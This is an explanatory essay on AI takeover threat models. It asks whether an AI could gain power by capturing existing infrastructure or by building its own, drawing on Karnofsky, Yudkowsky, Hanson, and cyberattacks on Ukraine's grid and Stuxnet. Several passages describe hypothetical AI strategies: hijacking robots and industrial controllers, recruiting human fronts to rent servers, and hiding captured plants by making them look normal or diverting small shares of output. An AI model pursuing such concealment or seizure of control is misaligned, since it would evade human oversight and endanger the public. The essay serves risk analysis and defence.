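# Whether AI would gain power by taking over existing infrastructure or by building its own

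## What are the two routes, and why does it matter which is easier?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software. They run on chips that companies own, in buildings that human staff power, cool and repair, and they can move objects only through machines that people have connected to them. Some researchers still think that later systems could end up with more power than people have, if they came to plan, research and persuade better than people do. To do so, they would need physical resources such as electricity, chips, factories, vehicles and perhaps weapons. An AI could gain the use of the enormous quantities that humans already have, or it could build its own.

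Writers disagree about whether existing infrastructure protects the humans who own it. Some think it does, because an AI that starts with no factories, power grids, banks or armies would have to catch up with a civilisation that took centuries to build them. Others point out that computers run much of this infrastructure, so a capable enough AI might only have to take control of those computers.

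Which route is easier affects what people should guard. If taking over existing infrastructure is easy, the danger begins once an AI can get into the machines, perhaps with little warning, and the remedies are network security, manual switches and care about what people delegate. An AI that has to build its own infrastructure needs land, ore and power, and probably a long time, during which people could notice the construction and stop it. The route also affects how an AI would have to treat people along the way, because a system that needs human engineers to run its power stations must avoid losing them.

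Such a system would have plenty of labour of the kind a person can do at a screen. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, estimates how much. It assumes that training the first AI able to do any remote job takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, the operations used in training would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could therefore run some hundreds of millions of copies for a year, which Karnofsky compares to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Both inputs are rough assumptions, but even a result a hundred times smaller would mean a workforce of millions, though one without tools of its own.

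### Terms

The *capital stock* is the machines, buildings, networks and vehicles available at a given time for producing things. *Taking over*, or co-option, means gaining the use of capital that humans built, whether by hacking, purchase, persuasion, delegation or force. This includes lawful acts, such as a company putting an AI in charge of a warehouse. *Subversion* is narrower. It means secretly exploiting a system's weaknesses to make it serve an intruder, without destroying it or seizing it by force. *Building new* means making factories, power plants, chips and robots under the AI's own control.

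Nobody builds a first factory without tools, and the tools come from the stock that already exists, so the two routes overlap from the beginning. The capital an AI controls when it begins to expand is its *starting stock*. The *doubling time* is how long a growing stock of machines, or their output, takes to double. If a starting stock K₀ doubles every d years, it reaches a target K after d × log₂(K/K₀) years. An AI with a thousandth of the capital it needs is ten doublings away. Capturing ten times as much at the outset saves a little over three of those doublings, which means more than three years if the doubling time is a year, and about three months if it is a month. Capture is therefore worth most to an AI whose own industry would grow slowly. (The formula flatters small beginnings. A tenth of a chip factory does not make a tenth as many chips; it makes none.)

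*Operational technology* is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to the office computers used for email and accounts. A common component is the *programmable logic controller*, or PLC, a small industrial computer that controls equipment such as pumps, valves and motors. At a waterworks, a PLC might read the level in a tank and start a pump when the level falls below a set mark. Anyone who can rewrite the PLC's program can control the pump, but not the chlorine deliveries or the electrician that the waterworks also needs.

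The word "control" needs care because it can mean at least four things. An intruder can disrupt a waterworks with a single command, if it is wrong enough. Directing the plant for an hour takes more, because the intruder must know which output opens which valve and have some way to measure how the water responds. Running it for months also requires repairs, supplies, and a human staff that is willing, deceived or absent. Finally, owning the output means deciding where the water, steel or chips go. The owner and the operator are often different. Shareholders own the product of plants they could not operate, and an AI that a firm employs to run a plant may do so for years while all the output goes to the firm's customers.

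Only lasting operation of infrastructure and a claim on its output increase what an AI can make. Disruption may still win a conflict, but it is a poor way to acquire an industry, and an AI that blacks out a grid may cut the power to its own data centre. In much of the argument about AI and infrastructure, people switch between these meanings of takeover, treating evidence that hackers can stop a machine as evidence that they could use it.

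### The comparison with chimpanzees

Introductions to AI risk often say that a more intelligent AI would be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented an influential version of this idea in his book *Superintelligence*. The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* reports that Bostrom attributes humans' dominant position to a slightly expanded set of cognitive functions. In a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

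Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, explains more exactly where the comparison goes wrong. Early humans had roughly the same brains as people today, but for most of their history they achieved little with them. What separates people today from chimpanzees is symbolic language and a technology that each generation inherits and improves, both of which developed among many people over thousands of years. Vinding describes the step from harvesting no energy beyond one's food to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year as a step from zero to one, which a later arrival can extend but not repeat. Vinding concludes that people overestimate how much a sudden improvement in one machine's "brain" would let that machine achieve by itself.

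Katja Grace makes a similar point in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) with two invented people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can have drinks sent from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from what other people worked out and built, and from banks and networks that let strangers coordinate. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project occupied a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. On this account, we should expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to accomplish what a very good person accomplishes, unless it is large enough to count as a society.

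If power lies in the accumulated stock, though, it matters a great deal who can get at it. Early humans had to make everything themselves, because chimpanzees had no grid, steelworks or money to capture. They also faced no opponent with an army and the power to switch them off. The comparison with AI therefore misleads in two directions, because an AI would have more to gain from taking over existing industry but would also face stronger opposition. Grace acknowledges that AI systems can probably extract the written part of the stock better than people can. For the rest, their power would depend on what society lets them do, including whether anyone employs them, pays them or grants them rights. That would restrain an AI that keeps to the rules, but it would do less to restrain one that steals access or one that people are eager to employ.

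### Three positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the plainest case for taking over existing infrastructure in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, they answer the objection that conquering the world takes a civilisation. They first reply that a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has, and estimate that around 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running in August 2025. They also guess that an AI could "piggyback" on human infrastructure until it had better ways to rearrange matter. It would use existing computers, take control of industrial machines, and set existing robots to build better robot factories and existing DNA laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed humans. They add that humans built their civilisation from nothing,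 while a superintelligence would start with an industrial base.

The supplement offers this sequence of steps as a guess. It does not say how the AI comes to control the machines, and it assumes they keep working while the replacement is built. Karnofsky, without assuming superintelligence, partly explains how AI could gain control, mostly without breaking into factories. Because AI is profitable, people would by default spread it through the economy and might give it robots and weapons themselves. Where they did not, AI systems could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property for them, and the authorities would see only human owners.

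Sceptics reply that machines are worth very little without their supply chains and workers. An essay on the AI Impacts blog considers what would happen if everyone on Earth died in something like present-day society. People run the power plants and make and fit replacement parts. The graphics processors on which AI runs last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains there is. An AI that killed everyone in those conditions would also be killing itself. To survive, it would have to be what the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, calls self-sufficient AI: systems and machines that could maintain themselves and keep expanding with no human labour, mental or physical. Grace also observes that a factory lets its owner use the knowledge of the people who built it, without the owner having that knowledge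 in explicit form. But gaining access to a factory's computer systems would not give an AI the workers' *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that nobody has written down.

The argument from supply chains is strong against an AI that has got rid of its workers, but much weaker against one that has kept them, because a captured plant that keeps its staff also keeps its mechanics and their tacit knowledge. Whether the workers would stay, and what they would notice, are separate questions from whether the machines could run without them.

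A third group doubts that an AI would need to capture anything or build in secret, because people would build the automated economy for it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do any remote job could also operate robots. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in a thousand hours, or six weeks. At that rate of return, investors would outbid everyone else for machine tools and builders, and production would enter an *industrial explosion*, very fast growth that is no longer limited by human labour. Binder estimates that output could double about once a year. Binder also doesn't expect governments to hold back for long, because a state that banned the robots would lose the profits to its neighbour, and a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much, including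 weapons.

Rodriguez, introducing an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares the same idea to wartime mobilisation. Car factories would switch to making robots, as governments once switched civilian plants to making arms, and an AI would coach unskilled workers by phone until there were enough robots. The guest expects an AI takeover to follow by default. Binder worries more about governments that no longer need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. In either case, people own the machines at first, and the contest is over who runs them and who owns what they make. The two routes are harder to tell apart here, because an industry that people build and an AI operates is new capital, but the AI gains it by taking over.

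### The 2008 debate over growing without trade

These positions go back to an older dispute. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), over whether one small project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool that makes tools for improving its own tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. The team had the right tools decades early but displaced nobody, and it dispersed after its funding shrank in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users,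 which a closed team does not get.

Yudkowsky expected something much faster. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a summary in which the rise in capability takes weeks or hours and probably yields full-scale molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. With such machines, the winner might not need much capital. Yudkowsky suggested in the 2008 exchange that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity could run a large number of human minds copied into software.

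Hanson (1999) had already raised the economic objection in *Dreams of Autarky*, arguing that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient units, from space colonies to "genie" factories that make anything from raw feedstock, even though people became rich through the worldwide division of labour. Regions isolated from the others grew more slowly. Atomic precision would make manufacturing equipment cheap, but that equipment accounted for about 5% of economic output, against 15% for manufacturing as a whole, and cutting the remaining manufacturing costs would require complete automation inside a single device. When Hanson reposted the essay in 2008, Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably come gradually, but expected the large gain to come at the end, because a plant cannot run at full speed until the last human has left the floor. He added that an ordinary computer does most of its own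 calculating instead of sending it to distant specialists. Hanson replied that automated plants could still specialise and ship parts to each other.

How much the objection matters depends on how quickly the project's output doubles. Hanson estimated that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years. A project that started with a millionth of world output and doubled every year without trading would match the world economy in about 21 years, which would give others ample time to copy or stop it. If it doubled every day, it would need about three weeks. Hanson's objection is that isolation lengthens the doubling time. That seems right for any industry made of today's mines, mills and chip plants, and Yudkowsky's faster case needed a technology that nobody had.

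Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly assumed that the project would start small. In Hanson's later restatement, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, it begins with resources that are tiny on a global scale. That assumption would fail if an AI could capture existing infrastructure. Yudkowsky touched on this possibility in a 2008 comment about an AI that takes over the internet's poorly defended computers and then holds them against rival AIs. The comment concerned computing power and left open whether an AI could also take over mills and power stations. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill now ask the old question about a leading country instead of a small team. A country with a large industrial base is only a few doublings behind the world, and it can trade until it chooses to stop.

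How far an AI could get by taking over existing infrastructure depends first on how much of the world's machinery can be controlled over a network, and how long it would keep working under a new controller. It also depends on how fast the AI can build, because captured industry must last until its replacement is ready. Suppose an AI's own plants have a thousandth of the capacity it would need to do without human industry. If that capacity doubles every year, the captured machines and the people who repair them must keep working for ten years, which is longer than a graphics processor lasts. If it doubles every month, they need to keep working for only ten months.

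## How much of the world's machinery can be commanded over a network?

A remote operator can do more with some connected machines than with others. At a minimum, software can read a machine's state, such as the temperature of a furnace. Often it can also switch the machine on or off, or change a setting. Some machines accept new tasks, so whoever programs them can have them make something their owner never planned. A few can move on command and work elsewhere. An AI that wanted to run an industry, and not just disrupt one, would need machines that accept new tasks, along with machines or people to move materials and make repairs.

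### Most capital takes no commands

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) put the country's fixed assets at $94.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. This is roughly the cost of replacing them in their present worn condition, excluding land. Structures, such as buildings, roads and pipes, made up $76.0 trillion, or 80%. Equipment, such as lathes, aircraft and computers, made up $11.2 trillion, or 12%. The other 8% was intellectual property, including software, research and films.

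Later Federal Reserve figures put the value of structures at $76.7 trillion at the end of the year, nearly seven times the $11.3 trillion in the Federal Reserve's equipment series. The Federal Reserve estimates that homes owned by households and nonprofit organisations account for $29.4 trillion of the structures, and private offices, shops, factories and other nonresidential structures for $22.0 trillion. Governments own most of the rest.

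The consultancy McKinsey estimates that the world's real assets were worth $620 trillion in 2025. This total is a poor guide to how much machinery exists, because the largest item is real estate, whose value rises and falls with the property market.

An intruder who could remotely command every piece of equipment in the United States would control 12% of the country's fixed capital by value. Adding consumer durables, such as private cars and refrigerators, which the accounts list separately at $8.5 trillion, raises the share to 19%. Both shares are upper limits, because some equipment, such as hand tools and dental chairs, can't be commanded remotely.

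Value is a poor measure of what commands can reach, though. A water main can't receive commands, but pumps and valves control where its water goes. Someone who controls the moving parts of a system can usually use the fixed parts too, and those last for decades with little maintenance. So the 80% protects people less than it appears to. It matters more to an AI that builds its own infrastructure, because that AI would need new factories and power stations, though it could do without the $29 trillion of homes.

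Intellectual property is the easiest part of the capital stock to steal over a network, because an intruder can copy it. The American accounts include $1.5 trillion of software and $5.3 trillion of research and development. But a copied turbine design is of little use to someone without a factory that can make turbines.

### What software can do to each kind of machine

| Kind of capital | Read its state | Switch it | Give it new tasks | Move it about |
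|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, pipes, walls | Only where sensors exist | No | No | No |
| Grid equipment | Usually | Often | No | No |
| Data-centre computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but their work can move |
| Industrial robot arms | Often | Yes | Within reach of the arm and its tool | No |
| Connected cars | Yes | Some functions | Very few | Only if they can drive themselves |
| Drones | Usually | Yes | Few | Yes, for short flights |
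| Humanoid robots | Yes | Yes | Many in principle, few done well | Yes, until the battery runs down |

Grid operators read voltages and open circuit breakers remotely, and some hackers have done so too. The US had about 119 million smart meters in 2022, or 72% of its electricity meters, according to the Energy Information Administration, and many of them let the utility disconnect a customer remotely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, warns that tampering with large numbers of household thermostats could burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. An intruder could use this access to supply or withhold power, but not to convert a substation to another use.

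Data centres are much more flexible. An administrator on another continent can start a server, stop it or give it entirely different work, and cloud computing companies sell this as a service. An AI could also run on a server it hijacked. Technicians still have to replace failed parts.

Many recent cars have a mobile data connection through which the maker can change their software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over their driver-assistance system and repaired them with a remote software update. But most connected cars still need a driver, so an intruder could perhaps track or immobilise them but could not send them anywhere.

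Drones go where an operator sends them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that factories made about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The number of drones in working order is harder to estimate, because military drones often fly only once. Many drones take commands only from a handset within radio range, and a typical small drone carries a camera or a light load for less than an hour.

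### Five million robot arms

Among existing machines, industrial robots come closest to a ready-made workforce. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted a record 5 million in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, September 2026). Factories in China installed 59% of the year's new robots, so an intruder who could reach only American plants would miss most of the newest ones.

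People greatly outnumber robots in manufacturing. IFR (2026) puts the world average at 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one robot to 66 people. The figure is 469 in Germany and 873 in Singapore.

All of these robots can take new tasks by definition, because the IFR follows the international standard, which defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". In practice, most are arms fixed to the floor that repeat one programmed job. A new program can send a welding arm to different points within its reach, but the arm will still be holding a welding gun.

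Robots used to be harder to reprogram than the definition suggests. In 1985 General Motors was building a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, that would run without people, but the robots could not tell car models apart or fit bumpers, and the company eventually closed the plant, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*. Manufacturers have since become much better at reassigning robots to new tasks. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, used robots to fit the round "home" button on earlier models and later used the same robots to install microchips. Hitachi has introduced software that gathers data from sensors and cameras across a factory and can alter operations in response. Rockwell Automation is testing a more autonomous plant at a small site in Singapore.

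These changes increase what an intruder could do from a single computer, but they have not removed the workers. The Siemens plant in Amberg, Germany, which makes 1,500 variants of machine controllers, produces about twenty times as much as it did in 1989 with roughly the same number of employees. An intruder there would therefore lose more output with each employee who left than in 1989.

### Makers that stay connected

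The firm that made a robot may be able to command it long after delivery. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics. Suppliers increasingly rent out these transport robots, and renting is already the dominant model in the United States. A supplier that rents out robots has good reason to stay connected to all of them for billing, maintenance and updates. Someone who broke into the supplier's systems might reach the machines of hundreds of customers at once, and an AI that the supplier had put in charge of the fleet might reach them without breaking in.

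In 2017 a team from the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro studied the controller of a commercial robot arm. They concluded that an intruder could damage the robot or make the arm slightly inaccurate, so that it produced faulty parts. The intruder could also endanger anyone nearby by giving the operator a false picture of what the arm was doing. But the team found fewer than thirty industrial robots when they searched the public internet, so at most factories an intruder would first have had to get into the plant's own network.

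Mobile robots may be more exposed. In 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several models from the Chinese maker Unitree, including two humanoids. The flaw gave an intruder complete control of a robot, which could then compromise others nearby with no human help. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had fixed most of the problems. Denain and Rivière put the company's share of the world market for four-legged robots at about 40%, so one flaw can affect a large part of the machines in a class.

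Both findings concern making robots misbehave. Getting useful work out of them depends on much more than the robot.

### A car plant under a new controller

The car industry is a favourable case for an intruder because it uses so many robots. It remains the largest buyer of them in the United States, with 13,500 of the 38,000 installed in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). Imagine a plant with 600 robot arms and three million square feet of floor, about the size of Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky. Car factories make roughly 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, by Denain and Rivière's figures, so this one would make 300,000 cars a year, or 1,200 each working day. Suppose an AI gains full command of every robot, conveyor and press in it, and nobody notices.

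The AI could make the cars the plant already makes, change the mix of models and colours, or run the line at a different speed. In the body shop, where most of the robot arms are, it could keep welding panels into car bodies with few people present. It could also ruin the bodies by moving the welds a few millimetres.

An AI that took control of a car plant over a network would soon run short of parts, because car makers keep small stocks and rely on lorries that arrive throughout the day. If the plant held enough for two days, the AI could get at most 2,400 cars before it needed deliveries, and it would be easier to order that many. Building even those would require people, because in most plants workers still fit much of the wiring, seats and trim by hand. Technicians also replace the worn copper tips of the welding guns and clear the conveyor when a part jams, and somebody has to drive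 the finished cars out of the yard.

If an AI took over a car factory to make something else, such as robots or mining vehicles, it might reprogram the robot arms within minutes. But the arms would need different grippers, the presses would need different dies, and the plant would need suppliers for parts it had never bought. Denain and Rivière report that Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles, even though Ford owned the plant, had the money and was still making cars.

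Control of the plant's office computers might be more useful to an AI than control of its robots. Suppliers ship what the purchasing system orders, and shift managers follow the production schedule. An intruder in those systems could keep the plant running as long as the staff believed its instructions came from the company and the suppliers got paid. It would then be directing people as well as machines, and the people would do the work that the robots cannot. But the plant would have to keep looking like a normal car plant, which rules out most of the things an AI might want to make there.

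### Could an AI hack humanoid robots and use them as hands?

Humanoid robots could in principle do the jobs for which the car plant still needs people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario for losing control of AI in which an AI hacks humanoid robots and so "gains immediate leverage in the physical world". It uses them to spread biological weapons, and once humans can no longer resist, it gradually rebuilds infrastructure under its own control. The paper describes current humanoids as rudimentary, so the claim concerns later models. That leaves open how much leverage the existing ones would give.

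There are few humanoid robots. The IFR counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) sold in 2025, but its sample does not cover all suppliers. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 humanoids of all sizes were produced that year. Because production had been doubling every six months, the total made by the end of 2025 would be only slightly higher, at about 21,000. If that trend held through 2026, the total is now around 85,000, or fewer than two for every hundred industrial robots. Denain and Rivière doubt that such a recent trend is reliable.

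Most of these robots cannot do useful work, according to Denain and Rivière, and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. The IFR adds that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely.

Some of this weakness lies in the software, and a capable AI would bring its own. Denain and Rivière point out that better software has often made up for limited hardware, as when the company Physical Intelligence got simple grippers to do precise work. If a person already operates a robot remotely, an AI could use the same channel. A humanoid might therefore become more skilful after being hacked, but it would have the same hands and battery and would still need spare parts.

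The small number of robots matters more for rebuilding than for the attack. An attack might need only a few robots, or none if the AI could hire people, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that other plans could rely less on robotics. Rebuilding needs far more. Denain and Rivière's staffing estimates imply that a factory the size of Tesla's in Texas takes between 2,000 and 6,000 people to run. If all 85,000 humanoids could each do a full worker's job, they could staff between 14 and 42 such factories, but none would be left for the mines, power stations and chip plants those factories depend on, or for repairing one another.

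The scenario becomes more plausible as the number of robots grows. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. An AI that gained control of the manufacturers' update systems at that point could command as many robots as a large city has workers, provided the robots had become good enough for people to want that many.

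## How much control have human hackers gained over physical systems?

Hackers working for governments have been breaking into industrial equipment for more than fifteen years. They have sabotaged a uranium enrichment plant and switched off parts of a national electricity grid. These attacks are some of the best evidence of what an intruder can do with machines that accept commands over a network, and of how long an intruder can keep control of them.

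In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hacking operations between states usually disappoint the governments that order them. This is because hackers have no force of their own and must work through machines that belong to someone else. They can usually do so only until the owner finds out. These limits also apply to anyone hoping to capture infrastructure.

### The subversive trilemma

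Hackers can attack a power station by using its own equipment against its owner, instead of bringing weapons as an army would. This costs less and is easier to deny, but it involves four difficult tasks: finding a weakness in a system that other people designed, exploiting it without alerting anyone, extending their access to the parts they need, and keeping that access until they have finished.

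These tasks take effort, which limits an operation's speed, intensity and control. *Speed* is how quickly the operation goes from start to first effect. *Intensity* combines the severity of the harm to each target with the number of targets. *Control* is the intruder's command over the system and over the effects of using it. Maschmeyer argues that, other things being equal, improving one tends to worsen the other two.

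Suppose hackers want to black out a city. They first have to learn how the grid company's systems work, which can take months. If they hurry, they learn less and are more likely to alert the staff or send a command with unexpected effects. To black out ten cities, they need access to more systems, and the staff of each extra company might notice them. They can reduce that risk only by preparing for longer. To be sure of cutting off only one city, they must study the network more closely and leave alone the parts they understand least. Maschmeyer concludes that hackers can maximise at most two of speed, scale and control, with a double loss in the third. The exceptions are what he calls "unicorn" scenarios, in which the hackers are both extremely skilled and extremely lucky.

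Hackers usually lose control once they are discovered, because the owner still has the machine and can cancel stolen passwords, delete the intruder's programs and repair the weakness that let them in. Soldiers, by contrast, still have their guns after they are discovered and have to be disarmed by force. But discovering hackers only helps if the owner acts. According to Maschmeyer, all the Ukrainian power companies that hackers attacked in 2015 had found signs of the intrusion months earlier, and none of them acted on those signs.

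### Five operations against Ukraine

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, using technical reports, leaked documents and interviews with 23 people in the country. He attributes all five to Russian-sponsored hackers, and four to Sandworm, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. He chose the conflict because conditions favoured the attackers. Russia is one of the world's leading cyber powers, its spies had already penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and much of Ukraine's industry ran on Russian technology.

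| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Disabled the commission's computers four days before a presidential election | Staff restored them from backups within about 20 hours |
| First power cut, 2015 | 19 months | Cut off about 225,000 customers | Staff restored power within 6 hours |
| Second power cut, 2016 | 31 months, including the first 19 | Cut off 203 megawatts of supply near Kyiv | Staff restored power within 75 minutes |
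| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and spread to 65 countries | None for the encrypted data |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked the computers of about 200 victims | Victims could recover their files |

Only the two power cuts involved physical equipment. They took the longest to prepare, and staff restored power within hours. NotPetya did far more damage with much less preparation, reducing Ukraine's economic output for 2017 by about 0.5%. But its makers could not control where it spread. It also hit organisations in Russia, including the state oil company Rosneft, and the United States responded with sanctions. With BadRabbit, Sandworm limited the spread and achieved almost nothing.

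These results fit the theory, but five cases are few, and some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. The 31 months for the second power cut include the 19 months before the first, so the hackers spent only about a year on new work. By Maschmeyer's dates, they began BadRabbit in about September 2016, three months before they began NotPetya, so it is hard to treat BadRabbit as a slower and more careful successor to NotPetya. Maschmeyer acknowledges that none of the five cases tested the prediction that hurrying, by itself, reduces both intensity and control.

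Maschmeyer counts an operation as successful if it helped Russia keep Ukraine out of the Western alliance or changed the balance of power between the two countries. An operation such as the power cuts could fail that test and still give the hackers a good deal of control over machines.

### The power cuts of 2015 and 2016

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers disconnected substations belonging to three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. Officials from several US agencies later interviewed the companies' staff. Their account, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, published by the US infrastructure security agency CISA, reports that the hackers struck all three companies within half an hour and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. At one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, thirty substations were out for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber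 Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre.

The companies' staff restored power everywhere within six hours by switching the substations back on manually, which the Soviet-era equipment still allowed. The intruders had tried to slow the repairs by erasing files and disabling communications equipment at the substations. This damage lasted longer, and CISA reported that all three companies were still running under constraints two months later. Although the owners lost remote control for months, the intruders held it for only part of an afternoon.

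The outage was small for the country as a whole. Maschmeyer calculates that it affected less than 1% of the population and about 0.015% of a day's energy consumption. SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on the power system as low, although they think the companies themselves probably saw it as high or critical.

The hackers needed much longer to prepare the blackout than the staff needed to end it. They sent their first deceptive emails to the companies in May 2014, and Maschmeyer estimates that they needed five months to reach the systems that control physical equipment and another fourteen to learn how to use them. They may have spent some of those fourteen months waiting for the right moment, since the attack came a month after saboteurs cut the power lines to Russian-occupied Crimea. SANS and E-ISAC say only that weak monitoring would have let the hackers stay inside for six months or more.

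Sandworm tried again a year later with a more ambitious program, which could in theory have damaged equipment and caused outages lasting several days. Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, it shut down a substation near Kyiv and cut off 202.9 megawatts. Maschmeyer estimates from average consumption that this was equivalent to about 600,000 households, but nobody has published a count of the customers affected. The staff had learned from the first attack and quickly switched to manual control, restoring all the power in an hour and a quarter. The hackers had had two and a half years to study Ukrainian grids, but they misunderstood a detail of how the equipment communicated, so the commands that should have caused lasting damage never reached it.

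### Stuxnet, and a British generator

In the best-known case of hackers sabotaging a physical process, a computer virus called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Researchers generally attribute it to American and Israeli intelligence. Technical evidence suggests that it took five years to develop, although *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate* (Maschmeyer 2022) gives a range of two to five. A security company in Belarus discovered the virus in 2010 because it had spread, apparently by accident, far beyond Natanz.

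Stuxnet came closer than the Ukrainian attacks to lasting control of an industrial process. Its makers wanted the centrifuges to fail without anyone suspecting sabotage, so the plant had to keep running during the attack. But Iranian engineers still ran the plant, supplied its uranium and electricity, and replaced the machines that broke, and the output belonged to Iran. The attackers could make the plant work badly, but they would have needed much more control to use it for their own purposes.

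*Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that an attack in July 2026 shut down a British power plant for four days. That is longer than the outages in Ukraine lasted, but the shutdown had no noticeable effect on the national supply. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" without naming it, while the link to Iran comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Telegraph. Nobody has published how the shutdown happened, so it is unclear whether the attackers kept the plant off for four days or its owner spent that time checking that it was safe to restart.

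### Disrupting a plant and running one

In all these cases, the intruders stopped equipment, damaged it or destroyed data. Neither Maschmeyer nor the American investigators describe hackers running a plant or a grid productively for their own ends, even for a day.

This does not prove that hackers cannot run physical systems for their own benefit, because there is little sign that anyone has tried. Russia wanted a weaker Ukraine and had no use for the electricity that Ukrainian substations carry to homes. Maschmeyer also defines subversion as producing harmful effects against an adversary, so a study using that definition would not include a hacker who quietly ran a factory at a profit. Criminals do use other people's computers productively, for example to generate cryptocurrency, sometimes for months. They can do this because the cryptocurrency reaches them over the network, whereas hackers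 who took over a steel mill would have to move the steel out by lorry or rail.

Still, these cases give some idea of how hard it would be to run a system after breaking into it. The hackers who attacked the Ukrainian grid in 2015 spent more than a year inside the control systems and learned enough to disconnect substations. Grid operators have to constantly match generation to demand, isolate faults before they spread, and send crews to the right place when a line comes down. An intruder who wanted to keep the power on would have to do nearly all of this correctly, or rely on the company's staff to do it, which is much more than causing a blackout requires.

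How long intruders kept their access also depended heavily on what they did with it. In Ukraine they kept it for months while they did nothing visible, but only for hours after they cut the power. Someone who wanted to keep control of a captured plant would therefore have to make everything look normal, like the intruder in the car plant. They might divert a small share of the output and hope the owner blamed waste or bad bookkeeping.

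Small diversions would add up only if the intruder made them in many places, which would make them harder to keep secret. An AI that secretly diverted 1% of the output of a thousand factories would gain the output of ten. If each owner independently had a 1% chance of noticing in any month, about ten would notice in the first month, and the chance that none would notice is roughly one in 23,000. Once one owner had found the intrusion and published how it worked, the other 999 could look for it too.

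Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for an intruder who wants to use a plant than for one who wants to wreck it, because a saboteur needs to stay hidden only until the damage is done. An AI that the owner had knowingly put in charge would need to hide its purposes but not its access.

### Healey's objections

In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict who has worked on the subject in the White House, agrees with Maschmeyer that speed, intensity and control trade off. He had made a similar observation in 2013, when he wrote that the effects of cyber attacks had been either widespread but fleeting or persistent but narrow. But he disputes how special the trilemma is and how much it limits attackers.

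One objection is that the trilemma is not specific to subversion. American bomber commanders planning daytime raids on Germany in the Second World War also had to balance speed, intensity and control. In his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) grants that all three matter in war but denies that they constrain an army in the same way. A bomb is just as destructive when the enemy knows it is coming, and the enemy cannot switch it off. Maschmeyer's argument is the more convincing one, and the distinction matters a good deal for capturing industry. An AI with armed people or machines at the factory gate might keep the factory after its owner found out, but it would need that force before it started.

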